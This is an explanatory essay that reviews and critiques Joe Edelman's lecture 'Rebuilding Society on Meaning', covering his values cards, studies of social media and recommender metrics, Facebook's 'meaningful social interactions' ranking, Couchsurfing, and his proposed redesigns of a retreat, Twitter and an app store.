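# Joe Edelman's "Rebuilding Society on Meaning" and the case for meaning-based institutions

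## The 2023 talk and its account of what markets, platforms and bureaucracies miss

"Rebuilding Society on Meaning" is an 80-minute recorded lecture by Joe Edelman, a designer and philosopher who came to social theory from the technology industry. He argues that markets, elections, social media feeds and bureaucracies help people reach their goals but supply too little of what people find meaningful, and that a society able to measure meaning could build better institutions. Edelman released the lecture on 17 January 2023 through the newsletter of The School for Social Design, an online school for people who design products and services. It was a free digest of what the school taught. The full text is online under a longer title, *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations with Meaning and Togetherness*.

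In the lecture, Edelman credits many people, first among them Ellie Hain, an artist and cultural strategist who made a companion talk about the project's social vision. Ben Gabbai and Sam Oshinake designed the school. Anne Selke and Nathan Vanderpool learned the methods from Edelman before there was a curriculum, and then taught there. Edelman also thanks several hundred students, with some embarrassment, because he says that until the last year or so most of them paid for the course and left with mixed results. He hopes to reach designers, technologists, social scientists, religious leaders and people worried about capitalism, and he closes with an appeal for funding. In a podcast conversation from the same year, The Jim Rutt Show's *Joe Edelman and Ellie Hain on Rebuilding Meaning*, he describes a narrower audience of entrepreneurs who want to make places worth spending time in but are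 using tools built for something else.

Edelman had worked at Couchsurfing, a site that matches travellers with hosts, and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. For some years he thought social media's problems were technological. By 2023 he described them in economic terms, as a failure of modern institutions to meet certain kinds of demand.

The demand these institutions do register reaches them mostly as choices. If someone buys a blue toothbrush when a red one was on the same shelf, an economist may infer that they wanted the blue one more, and call this a revealed preference. Online platforms rely on the same inference. The 2025 review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that "keep users entertained" is too vague an aim to determine which posts each user sees first, so platforms use counts of behaviour, called engagement metrics,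 instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's ranking system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, treats engagement metrics as revealed preferences added together.

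### Goals, and the things people build for them

The argument starts from two sets of questions about the next day or two. What do you want to get done, speed up or hand to someone else? And what do you want to linger on, or make sure to notice because it is meaningful? Edelman says most people can answer both, but they answer the first faster and in far more detail. He attributes this to practice, since people write to-do lists all the time and almost never write lists of things to cherish.

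Answers to the first set of questions are goals, and answers to the second are what he calls sources of meaning, or values. Values are ways of attending and choosing that a person has found to be part of living well. A student on an education platform may have the goal of passing a test, and may also find meaning in following a question wherever it leads. An entrepreneur who interviews that student about "pain points" will hear about the test and build a product to help students pass it.

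Edelman sorts what gets built into three kinds:

- A funnel moves everyone towards one and the same goal. A supermarket checkout is a funnel.
- A tube speeds each person to their own goal, as Google search and Amazon do.
- A space is a setting for living by a source of meaning, such as a jam session, a journal or a talk around a campfire.

You can recognise a space because the people in it would not want to rush or delegate it, even if it is unpleasant. One product can be all of these at once. For example, a messaging app is a tube while someone sends a message, and a space while they think about whom they want to stay close to. Much therefore depends on what the designer notices. Edelman told Rutt that he had seen staff disagree about this at Khan Academy, the non-profit that publishes video lessons, where some designers wanted to serve curiosity and some business staff wanted to keep focusing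 on test results.

### Piling up strangers

Inarticulate customers would explain why designers overlook spaces, but not why spaces would decline. To explain that, Edelman tells a story about three people who begin by doing things for their friends. Margaret cooks a dinner for two of them, Sandra gets two others to play a game, and William writes a poem and organises a reading.

Margaret, Sandra and William all make spaces, but their work reaches few people. Only Margaret's friends taste her cooking, and William has a tiny audience even if he is a great poet. Because nobody competes, the best work has no way to reach more people. Society then reorganises, with Margaret opening a restaurant, Sandra running public events and William becoming a "content creator". More people eat well, at lower cost, and talent is rewarded. A footnote to the talk's first chapter adds that if Margaret's restaurant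 is full, her customers can find another one down the street, so the system can grow to meet demand.

The drawback is that each of them now briefly serves a series of people who do not know one another, which Edelman calls piling up strangers. Margaret has no time to learn what dish a customer loved as a child, so she is more likely to serve pizza. Sandra has to drop her best games, which worked among people who knew each other well, add introduction rounds, and perhaps market the evening to "discerning singles" so that guests will put up with strangers. William used to improvise with his friends, but now he produces while they consume, and it is hard to do anything else. Edelman sees the same structure behind every button marked "purchase", "apply now" or "follow".

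He concludes that piling up strangers made funnels and tubes cheaper and spaces more expensive. The claim about funnels and tubes is easy to believe, but the one about spaces needs more argument than he gives it, since Margaret can still cook for her two friends on her night off. His cases show only that a maker of spaces who wants to earn a living or reach a wider public takes on costs that a maker of funnels never faces.

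Edelman traces this step to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in "The Nature of the Firm" why some industries consist of large companies and others of networks of contractors. Part of Coase's answer was transaction costs. Where finding and negotiating with many contractors costs too much, firms that employ people directly will win. Edelman thinks the effort of getting to know people shapes a whole society in a similar way, and he explained how in a later podcast episode, Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024). Someone who repairs windscreens needs to know the model of the car and little else. Planning a surprise party to suit one particular person requires having known them for a long time, so hardly anyone sells such parties. Buying a flat alone is simple, but friends who want to buy a house together must first negotiate with one another.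 Markets therefore favour desires that are shallow and individual.

The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked why nobody is getting rich by satisfying people's deeper desires if people care so much about them. Edelman agreed that the demand is enormous, but said buyers struggle to say beforehand what they want or to check afterwards whether they got it. Sellers therefore make more money by hinting at friendship to sell a beer than by supplying the friendship. He compared this with medicine before health insurance, when quacks prospered. This is a good answer, but it is a different theory, because it attributes the problem to buyers' lack of information, which would remain even if coordinating with friends took no effort.

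### Disdain and bureaucracy

Edelman argues that several further effects widen the initial gap. Because people are anonymous, distracted and alone when companies deal with them, companies come to believe that pizza is all anyone wants, an attitude he calls "corporate disdain". Builders of funnels and tubes are the ones who succeed, so business courses teach their habits as "best practice", including surveying customers on how quickly they reached a goal. Recommender systems, the software that picks what to show each user, inherit the same bias because they are trained on what people click on when alone, which may differ from what those people would choose with friends or after reflection.

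People change too, hurrying and starting to treat meaning as a private luxury for later. Edelman thinks the worst change is that they lose the vocabulary to object. A scientist or teacher may sense that the job means less every year but be unable to name what has been lost, and so be unable to defend it.

As a result, he says, life increasingly resembles a bureaucracy, in which every encounter is about getting something done and moving on. Schools have become funnels into careers, laboratories have become funnels for citations, and democracies, once places of debate, have become funnels for making voters angry. The same has happened in private life, where people fill in forms and swipe through profiles to find a partner, and tick a box when they have drunk enough water.

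### The debt to Sen

Edelman takes what he calls the essence of the argument from the economist Amartya Sen. As Edelman reads him, Sen showed that information about what people choose is too poor a basis for good social choices, even with information about their wellbeing added, and that other kinds of facts are needed as well. Sen's proposal, the capability approach, judges how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. He calls these doings and beings "functionings", and a typical one is taking part in the life of a community.

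This is close to Edelman's position, and he says he would rather have a Nobel laureate lead the revolution than lead it himself. But he finds the capability approach inadequate for social apps for two reasons. First, people move through a feed click by click, and a catalogue of functionings is too coarse to guide a recommender, since two quite different posts might both count as community life. Second, whoever runs a platform can shape what its users do by choosing whom to amplify, and Sen's approach has no test for telling a functioning that matters to someone from one that the people around them expect. Edelman designed his values cards, short records of single sources of meaning, to supply both the detail and the test.

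### Did people simply choose television?

The talk opens with a brief, simplified history of how people spend their evenings. People in most rich countries used to sit on the porch with their neighbours or go to the pub. Then families watched television together, then each room got its own set, and now each person looks at a phone. Edelman takes this as evidence of unmet demand for togetherness. A defender of revealed preference would say that it shows demand being met, because people bought televisions when they could have sat on the porch for free.

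Edelman's 2021 draft had stated the case for relying on people's choices well. Defenders can argue that choices carry detailed information about how each person wants to live. Choices show what people prioritize when they face real trade-offs, which survey answers don't require. People make choices in every part of life, and those who are neither introspective nor eloquent make them as well as anyone else. On this view, anyone who overrules those choices should explain why doing so isn't paternalism.

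He replies that people can choose only among the options they have. In the draft he invents Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because her children would otherwise go hungry. Her choice is little evidence that the job is good, because she wants a better situation to choose from. Sellers can also make a product necessary for things that people once did without it, as when finding work comes to require a social media account. The porch is a similar case, since once the neighbours have gone indoors, no single household can choose an evening with them.

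On its own, the reply is too convenient, because it would excuse any choice a critic dislikes. Testing it requires offering people the missing option and seeing who takes it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) came close to doing that in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in December 2025.

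The experimenters asked students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Real money was at stake. The experimenters would later draw an amount at random and make the offer only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The students priced three situations.

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| You leave, everyone else stays | Want $55 on average; 92% want some payment | Want $47; 86% want some payment |
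| You leave, and the other participants have had the same offer | Want $39; about 72% want some payment | Want $37; about 69% want some payment |
| You and all the other participants at your university leave | Would pay $24; 60% would pay something | Would pay $6; 46% would pay something |

The first row is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users. If u(1, X) is the value of using an app when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) is the value of not using it, then the usual measure for these free apps is u(1, X) − u(0, X). Economists commonly set u(0, X) to zero, assuming that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared using the app with a world in which nobody does, which gives u(1, X) − u(0, 0). The difference between the two measures is the cost of being left out. Subtracting the averages in the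 table gives about $79 over four weeks for TikTok and $53 for Instagram.

The researchers used a navigation app as a check, and it kept a large positive value even when everyone would lose it together. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would also pay to have it gone from campus.

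The study has limits. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The collective shutdown depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of the Instagram shutdown at about 45%. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with the 60% who were willing to pay for a month-long collective shutdown.

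Even so, the result shows that people can use a platform that isn't good for them without being irrational or addicted. It supports the rest of Edelman's story less well. The pressure on these students comes from their peers on campus and has little to do with strangers, and nobody offered them an alternative such as a porch. A follow-up experiment by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, suggests that some of them might move to other social apps. It found that people value those apps substantially more when everyone leaves TikTok at once than when only they leave.

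### Do feeds show people what they say they want?

Edelman makes a separate charge against recommenders, and Milli and colleagues tested something close to it in February 2023. They recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order, without seeing which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

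Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked to the latest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the latest posts, by 0.18. The algorithm also favoured tweets whose authors sounded angry (0.47) and tweets that were hostile across party lines, whether to the reader's opponents or allies (0.24). These gaps are modest, and the first counts against Edelman, because ranking by engagement did no worse than showing the latest posts for most of what people read.

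Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences also had a drawback. When the researchers tried it, the feed became calmer, but mostly because it showed less from the other political side. Attacks on that side stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank, and their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, so a real feed built this way might behave differently. *PNAS Nexus* published the audit in March 2025.

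A newer study comes closer to Edelman's question by comparing people's feeds with their values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) on 19 broad values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with users' stated values (−0.15). The mismatch was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

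Likes and reposts tracked people's values well in both parties, but replies did not, presumably because people reply to argue. X's formula has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 engagement events from 149 people, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. If the mechanism holds, the problem is less that X learns from behaviour than that it weights replies so heavily, and the company could fix that without measuring anyone's sources of meaning.

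### The long decline

All this evidence concerns social media in the 2020s, but Edelman's claim is much broader. He says that education, science, art and democracy were "space dominated" 60 or 80 years ago and have decayed since, but he gives no figures for any of them. In an older introduction that he cut from the talk, he distinguishes his explanation from "Bowling Alone", the phrase Robert Putnam made famous with his book on the decline of American clubs and associations. The literature on that decline would have been the natural place to look for figures.

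The passage on trauma is weaker still. Edelman finds it odd that modern countries have so much trauma when life is harder elsewhere and was harder in the past. He suggests that people lack spaces to feel their way through bad events. He offers no evidence that trauma is more common, rather than more often diagnosed or freely discussed.

The timing is also a problem. Restaurants, shops and elections brought strangers together in large numbers long before the 1940s, so the cause seems to precede its effect by a century or more. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Edelman answers that markets had plenty of shallow and individual wants to satisfy first, and that their bias became a serious problem mostly in the second half of the twentieth century. That could be right, but television also became cheap and good in that period, and nothing in the talk helps us tell which explanation is correct.

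## Measuring meaning: a chain of bars, Couchsurfing and Facebook

Anyone who builds a space today has to find out whether it works. Companies make what they measure, and Edelman thinks nobody can yet measure meaning, so things tend to lose it as they grow. In *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations with Meaning* he imagines someone who wants to run a bar where friends can relax and connect. The owner of a single bar can look around the room to see whether they do, but the owner of a chain has to compare branches on a dashboard, and it is hard to find a number that measures this.

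Beer sales might rise because people are less absorbed in their conversations. Visitor numbers may depend more on location and marketing. People often smile when they relax with friends, so the owner could install cameras and software to count smiles per hour. But the most efficient way to raise that count is to bring in a comedian. Once the branches compete, one bar puts a drug in the air, and another offers half price to people who bring smiling friends. Even without such offers, customers may start leaving their gloomier friends at home.

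Edelman argues that any measure of behaviour can be manipulated, because behaviour can always be forced, bribed or steered. Measuring feelings or desires instead doesn't help, because social pressure works on those too. If people are told that a good person is vulnerable, or strong, many will try to want to be that way. He concludes that what people really care about can't be a behaviour, feeling, goal or desire.

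That doesn't follow, because pain matters a great deal and a drug can change it. The example of the bars shows only that smiles and feelings are bad targets when somebody profits from raising them. That is still a good reason to look for a measure that is harder to fake.

### The values card

Edelman's measure starts just before behaviour, with what a person pays attention to while choosing. A values card has a title and, in the middle, a list of the things someone attends to and chooses by. At the bottom it describes how life goes when they live that way. The card counts as theirs only if it passes three checks:

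- The list matches what they attend to and how they choose.
- Their reasons are diffuse. Someone with one sharp reason, such as pleasing a boss or fitting in, has a goal.
- They can connect the card to meaningful experiences in their own past.

The detail matters because a word like "creativity" can describe people who need different things. In the talk, Bilal misses riffing with a brainstorming partner, so he attends to conversational rhythm and to finding the right companion. He needs a low-stakes place where he can try out several partners. Florencia has had enough riffing and wants to do deep work on her longest-lasting curiosities, so she needs quiet and colleagues who know the context. Both would tick "creativity" on a survey, but either would be stuck in the other's ideal environment.

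Here is how the cards might change the comparison between two bars. The figures are invented.

| One evening | Bar with a comedian | Quiet bar |
|---|---|---|
| Patrons | 100 | 100 |
| Smiles per hour | 900 | 400 |
| Patrons with a card about relaxed talk among friends | 40 | 50 |
| Those who could live by that card at the bar | 10 (25%) | 40 (80%) |

The comedian's bar gets far more smiles than the quiet bar but scores far lower on the value its owner cares about. Suppose its manager then offers a free drink to anyone who reports a good conversation, and 25 more of the 40 patrons say they had one. The score rises to 35 out of 40, or about 88%, and overtakes the quiet bar's, although the conversations are no better than before. An interviewer could catch this by asking what those patrons noticed and chose, but interviews are much more expensive than a camera.

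### Attention and breakfast

Edelman explains the theory behind the cards in his 2021 draft, using the example of saying something witty to colleagues. Choosing that remark over a second-best one is a small decision. He made the bigger decision earlier, when he started looking for witty things to say, because that determined which remarks he had to choose from. He uses the term "attentional policy" for a habit of looking for a certain thing in a certain kind of situation.

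These policies compete for attention. Someone searching for a witty reply has less attention left for finding a kind one, so keeping a policy uses up attention as buying a product uses up money. The policies are also more specific than a phrase like "be honest", which might mean showing what you feel about each subject or preventing any false impression your words could leave.

Some attentional policies are sources of meaning and others aren't. Edelman gives the example of shopping for breakfast, when he considers what each item costs, how filling it is, how his body will feel afterwards, and whether the taste will pull him out of his morning routine. The first two policies are instrumental. He follows them because money is tight this month and he works better after a big breakfast, and he could give them up without feeling that his life was poorer. He calls the other two constitutive, because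 his life would seem diminished if he never noticed taste or how food made him feel. Somebody else might sort the four differently, since frugality could be part of living well for a monk.

In another draft from the same year, Edelman (2021) pictures the two kinds of justification as a chain and a star. If I speak carefully to avoid annoying my boss, and I avoid annoying my boss so that I won't be fired, my reasons form a chain, which fails if one link breaks. Honesty with friends is a star because it has many different benefits, and an honest person wouldn't stop being honest if one of them were lost.

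An interviewer can also ask whether someone would hand the activity to a clone, or drop it if the benefits arrived anyway. Edelman reports that these tests almost always agree, but he gives no data, and they might sometimes disagree. For example, a nurse may sit with dying patients only because she believes nobody should die alone. Having such a sharp reason would make the activity a goal, yet she might refuse to let a clone take her place.

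Much of this comes from three philosophers. Charles Taylor described the terms people use to judge some options as noble and others as mundane. Edelman's own step is to treat using such a term as attending to a particular aspect of a choice, which makes measurement look possible. He takes from Ruth Chang an account of how people choose with these terms and how hard choices can lead them to develop new ones. David Velleman gives a reason for having values at all, which is that people planning a life or building a community would want members who had them.

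### Counting only meaningful choices

Edelman proposes a replacement for revealed preference based on constitutive policies. A choice counts as meaningful only if a constitutive policy guided both the search for options and the selection among them. Every meaningful choice is a revealed preference, but this criterion excludes many revealed preferences.

Janet, who accepted the soul-crushing job to feed her children, says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An interviewer would check that this is a constitutive policy for her and then ask what else she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have come across many different ones. If she was desperate for any job that paid, her list will be narrower, and the interviewer can learn little about her values from her choice.

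This would stop rewarding companies that corner people, but it would discard information about the people they corner. Poor people make more of their choices under pressure, so fewer of their choices would count. Edelman has suggested that votes driven by instrumental concerns should perhaps count differently too. A tenant voting for lower rent might then have less say than a comfortable neighbour voting for a more beautiful park. He proposes asking people like Janet whether they wish their situation had been different, and using the answers in welfare calculations, but he admits he isn't sure how. Without that step, Janet could fare worse under the new relation than under revealed preference.

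It also has to distinguish constitutive from instrumental policies, and Edelman has since blurred that distinction. On the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2024, he said the difference between instrumental and intrinsic value is "a bit of a spectrum", with having a spouse somewhere in the middle. That is plausible for spouses, but a spectrum makes it harder to apply a rule about which choices to count.

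### What Couchsurfing measured

Edelman tried to measure something like meaning long before he wrote the theory. He says Couchsurfing tried to maximise the meaningful time its users spent with each other, rather than the number of transactions. Tristan Harris, who later founded Time Well Spent with him, described the calculation in a TEDx talk. The company estimated how many hours a host and guest had spent together and asked both how positive the experience was. It then subtracted the time people spent on the website and called the result "net orchestrated conviviality".

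Most websites would have counted those hours online as a success. But the formula combined a behaviour with a feeling, and by the talk's standards both can be manipulated. It also didn't distinguish a guest who wanted adventure from one who wanted a long conversation.

Input's *Paradise lost* recounts the company's unhappy later history. Couchsurfing launched in 2004 and ran as a non-profit until 2011, when it became a business and raised $7.6 million from investors. Under a chief executive appointed in 2012, advertising and easier sign-up brought in many less committed users. Guests took longer to find hosts because few of the many people who wanted a couch offered one. The company laid off more than 40% of its staff in October 2013, and in May 2020 it began charging most members for access. In Quartz's *Couchsurfing’s downfall is a stark lesson in choosing profits*, one long-standing host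 complained that the site had put membership growth ahead of good encounters. Only one guest failed to turn up in the writer's first four years of hosting, but several did in the next two.

The company's troubles had more to do with money and management than with the metric, so this history doesn't discredit it. But Couchsurfing still needed investors, even though it measured good hours. According to its co-founder Daniel Hoffer, its figures in 2015 were too weak for another round of venture capital, and a new investor then took control. The metric could also miss serious harm to a few guests, because the total of pleasant hours could keep rising anyway. Reports of sexual assault by hosts grew more frequent after the influx of users, though the chief executive at the time attributes the increase to a more aggressive internal effort to confront the problem.

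### From Time Well Spent to "meaningful social interactions"

"Time Well Spent" was the original name of the Center for Humane Technology. Edelman and Harris hoped that companies would maximise time well spent instead of time spent, an idea Edelman now calls naive. But RadicalxChange's biography, *Joe Edelman*, says teams at Facebook, Google and Apple adopted his metrics, and his Alignment Forum profile says they "led directly" to changes in how Facebook's News Feed and Apple's App Store ranked things.

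Independent sources support a weaker claim. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Choices, Values, and Interfaces* (2019) credits him with coining the phrase, and Mark Zuckerberg took it up at Facebook. Alpert (2018), in *Metrics by proxy*, also used it to explain the company's reasoning, though she was a Facebook engineer who did not work on those metrics. The two detailed press accounts of the ranking change, both based on internal documents, do not mention Edelman or his surveys.

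According to those accounts, Facebook made the change to reverse a decline in commenting, liking and resharing in 2017. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company put together the first version of a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and ran experiments to see how much people would post after receiving extra likes or comments.

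Facebook launched the system in January 2018. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. In the points system, a like was worth 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment could qualify with about five different words. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

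The surveys had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Yet a short comment from a stranger, whether kind or insulting, scored 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what followed. Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. In company surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

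Some of this evidence comes from people with an interest in blaming the algorithm. The head of BuzzFeed, who complained that it rewarded divisive posts, was losing traffic. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The algorithm also had benefits, as users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and the fall in comments slowed. But Facebook's own data scientists had little reason to exaggerate the harm, and they concluded that the heavy weight on reshares had amplified angry voices.

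Facebook later changed some of the weights, reducing the angry reaction to 1.5 points and, in 2020, to zero. According to Metz, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

This is strong evidence for Edelman's criticism of behavioural proxies. Facebook asked people what was meaningful, used their answers to assign weights to different behaviours, and got more of those behaviours. It repeated the error of the bar that counts smiles, but with billions of users. It did not test values cards, because nobody asked users what a particular exchange had meant to them. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Joe Edelman on the Power of Values*, Edelman suggests a different approach to the News Feed, in which Facebook could ask people sharing a news story why they care and display that reason above the link. For example, someone might share a story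 about coal miners because they care about friendships in a small town.

Facebook's response to its own research counts more heavily against Edelman's larger hope that better information would change what companies do. In 2020 staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but not to launching it if there was a "material tradeoff" with the metric. By then Facebook was already failing to act on two years of its own research showing what the metric rewarded, though values cards would have given it better evidence.

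### Who can check a card?

Edelman concedes that his method requires more introspection and articulacy than revealed preference, and that its results are much harder to verify. The first is a problem for his argument because he also says in the talk that people have lost the vocabulary for meaning, so the method would work worst for those who most need it. He proposes better interviewing, and mentions a working prototype in which a language model asks people about meaningful experiences and gives them cards. That would help people who struggle to articulate their values, but they could also accept a well-written value out of politeness.

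Verification is the harder problem. Edelman has argued that attentional policies are at least theoretically observable, since someone could watch a shopper's eyes and hands. Economists who study limited attention are less hopeful. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) calls the set of options a person considers "inherently unobservable", so it has to infer both attention and preference from choices. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* that choices can reveal little about preferences. The standard model recovered no preferences for 63% of their experimental subjects. When they also assumed that everyone compares at least two options, they could recover about a third of the preferences that full attention would have revealed.

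These economists study which options people notice, whereas Edelman wants to know which qualities people look for, and he can interview them as well as watch them. But interviews bring back the problem of the free drink, because once a bar's budget depends on the answers, somebody will coach the customers. Interviews work well when nothing depends on the answers, as when a designer wants to understand a dozen users.

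The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has an objection that would hold even if everyone answered honestly. He argues that institutions need measures that let a distant manager compare one place with another, and that a measure does this well only after it has lost most of its context. People then start to pursue the measure instead of the richer value behind it. In his Dialectic interview, *C. Thi Nguyen*, he warns that attention to quantifiable outcomes can blind people to values that depend on context.

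Values cards address part of this, because they are written in words and keep the difference between Bilal's creativity and Florencia's. But the owner of 300 bars won't read every card. She will ask for the percentage of patrons who could live by the values on their cards, and her managers will learn to raise it. She could still open the cards behind the number, as Edelman might reply, but she wanted a dashboard because she had no time to visit the bars.

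## Four redesigns: a research retreat, Twitter, an app store and TikTok

The second half of the talk, *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations with Meaning*, moves from measuring meaning to designing for it. Edelman starts with a retreat for scientists and ends with TikTok, and the larger designs are less finished. He says he has no plan for getting app stores or social networks to change and only wants to show that alternatives are possible.

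### The retreat

The retreat is meant for "deep work", one of Edelman's own values, which means working for years on something that may never succeed. People who live by it attend to curiosities they could pursue for months without a quick result, colleagues they can think with patiently, and whether they have enough open time and quiet.

The designer first lists what a participant does at the retreat, which is to apply, pay, arrive, attend a welcome ceremony, pick a room, and then divide the days between the library, tea and meals. Applying and paying belong in funnels, where hosts and participants should ideally want the same thing. The library and the tea room are spaces, so each needs a values card, and the organisers can ask participants whether the room lets them attend to what the card lists. The order of events also matters, because if people choose rooms after the ceremony, some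 will spend the ceremony worrying about getting a good one.

Edelman calls this crowding out, meaning that pressing goals or social expectations displace a source of meaning. Funders are a more serious case because, if they stay all week, scientists who need money will network instead of working. He would therefore invite funders for one day, preferably the first. Politeness can have a similar effect when scientists feel they must show interest in everyone's research. That pressure will be stronger if they must review each other at the end and the scores have consequences.

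Even without these pressures, a scientist may be unable to do deep work because she hasn't found a question that will hold her interest, or colleagues who share that interest. Edelman calls these earlier, less meaningful actions "hard steps", and he designs features to make them easier.

| Hard step | Feature of the retreat |
|---|---|
| Finding a question that will last | A workshop on surfacing your deepest questions |
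| Devising experiments | A daily meeting where people help each other do it |
| Arranging suitable days | Participants describe their ideal working day beforehand, and organisers try to provide it |
| Finding colleagues | Tea-room badges that show each person's questions |
| Giving useful feedback | Coaching |

Edelman grants that these ideas may seem obvious, but says they do only after someone has thought through the hard steps. *Introducing Hard Steps*, a chapter of his school's textbook, *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, explains how to identify them. The designer writes an "absurdly detailed" story about living by a value, picks out each action that made it possible, and describes that action in terms general enough to apply elsewhere. In the chapter's example, someone planning an event for prospective business partners recalls a dance workshop where he noticed a stranger struggling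 with the choreography. He told her about a time when he couldn't keep up either, and she came to confide in him. One hard step was showing compassion, so a host at his event could read out founders' hardships anonymously and let others respond.

The chapter also has a sensible rule that the design should make a step easier without doing it for people, since doing it is part of living by the value. In another, less careful sketch, founders can get in only with a testimonial that somebody has trusted them with a secret, and "vulnerability assessors" score the sensitivity of people's stories from one to five. The sketch is only an exercise, but this entry requirement would give people a reason to collect secrets, and that kind of goal crowds out vulnerability.

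The retreat has a similar problem with money. Winning a job or a grant is on Edelman's list of hard steps, so the funders who distract scientists from deep work also make it possible. Confining funders to the first day works only if they make their decisions that day. Otherwise, scientists would spend the rest of the retreat waiting to hear about their applications. A good week can also do little for a scientist whose employer wants several papers a year, so the organisers would have to check much later whether anyone was still working on the same question.

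### Twitter

Edelman then applies the same hard steps to Twitter. He admits this may sound like a joke, since short posts are close to the opposite of deep work, but he has found colleagues there. In the podcast *Joe Edelman on Designing Meaningful Things*, Wright (2022) asked him how design shapes what people do online. Edelman, who had no university post, compared Twitter to a department water cooler.

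His example is Andy Matuschak, who gave him notes on the talk. Matuschak sees a box under one of his tweets with a question about whether his thinking has evolved. He clicks it, selects earlier tweets on the topic, names the users who helped him, perhaps adds a line about what changed, and posts the result as an "evolution thread". Readers can see which questions he has stuck with and how diligently, which helps them judge whether he would make a good colleague. The people he credits learn that their feedback was useful, and others can see what useful feedback looks like.

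Edelman presents this as proof that hard steps carry over from one setting to another. It shows that a list made for a retreat can suggest a good idea for an app, but not that people would do more deep work. Edelman himself says only that they "probably" would.

In *Weaving the Social Fabric*, an earlier draft lecture, Edelman imagines an app with a button for requesting mentorship. The company drives people to press it and tells investors that "mentorships" are rising, though it has counted only button presses. Twitter could count evolution threads in the same way. Users might learn to gain followers by changing their minds in public and thanking somebody famous. A feed that gives heavy weight to predicted replies would also favour quarrels over slow changes of mind. Edelman looked for pressures like these at the retreat, but he applies only the hard steps to Twitter.

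### The app store

People can use a good space only if they find it, and recommenders increasingly determine what they find. Edelman's redesigned app store would therefore keep a database of the sources of meaning that most often go unfilled, starting with a few hundred. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 080*, his team had about 4,000 distinct values cards after merging duplicates, with some far more common than others, so a few hundred might cover much of what people lack. The store would also record whether each user has friends to share a source of meaning with, where in their life a new space might fit, and which hard steps are blocking them.

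Suppose the app store recommends an app called Matter to Edelman because he wants intellectual community. Later it asks him questions based on the middle of his values card, such as whether he is finding companions who share his interest, whereas a star rating might show only that he enjoys the app. His answers affect how the store ranks Matter. They also go into a report card on the store, which covers the time he has spent in recommended apps and whether it was meaningful. He could then compare Apple's recommendations with Facebook's. Edelman suggests that third parties such as insurers could reward recommenders that keep people healthy and fulfilled.

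The report card could easily reward the wrong apps if it counted meaningful hours. One app might take half an hour to introduce you to a reading group, which you then attend for a year without opening the app again. Another might keep you reading comments for 40 hours, a quarter of which you say were meaningful. The second app would be credited with 10 meaningful hours and the first with half an hour at most. Couchsurfing's old formula, which subtracted time spent online, would have handled this better. Asking whether you have found companions would help too, but then the store would have to work out which app deserves credit for a friend you met months ago.

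Sellers would also learn when users receive the questions. Matter could send users a cheerful message about their new companions the day before, or nudge lonely users to delete the app early so that most of those left to answer are contented.

It's also unclear who would pay. A store funded by commissions loses revenue whenever the best recommendation is a free app or a local choir. An insurer has a financial reason to reward fulfilment only where it reduces claims, which might be true of easing loneliness but probably not of satisfying a taste for long research questions. Wright, who works on insurance, argues that people buy it only when compelled. Edelman replied that prudence comes more easily to people with predictable incomes and prudent friends. That may be true, but it's still unclear who would be the first to buy an insurance policy on meaning. If employers or governments paid instead,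 they would probably want a say in what counts as meaningful.

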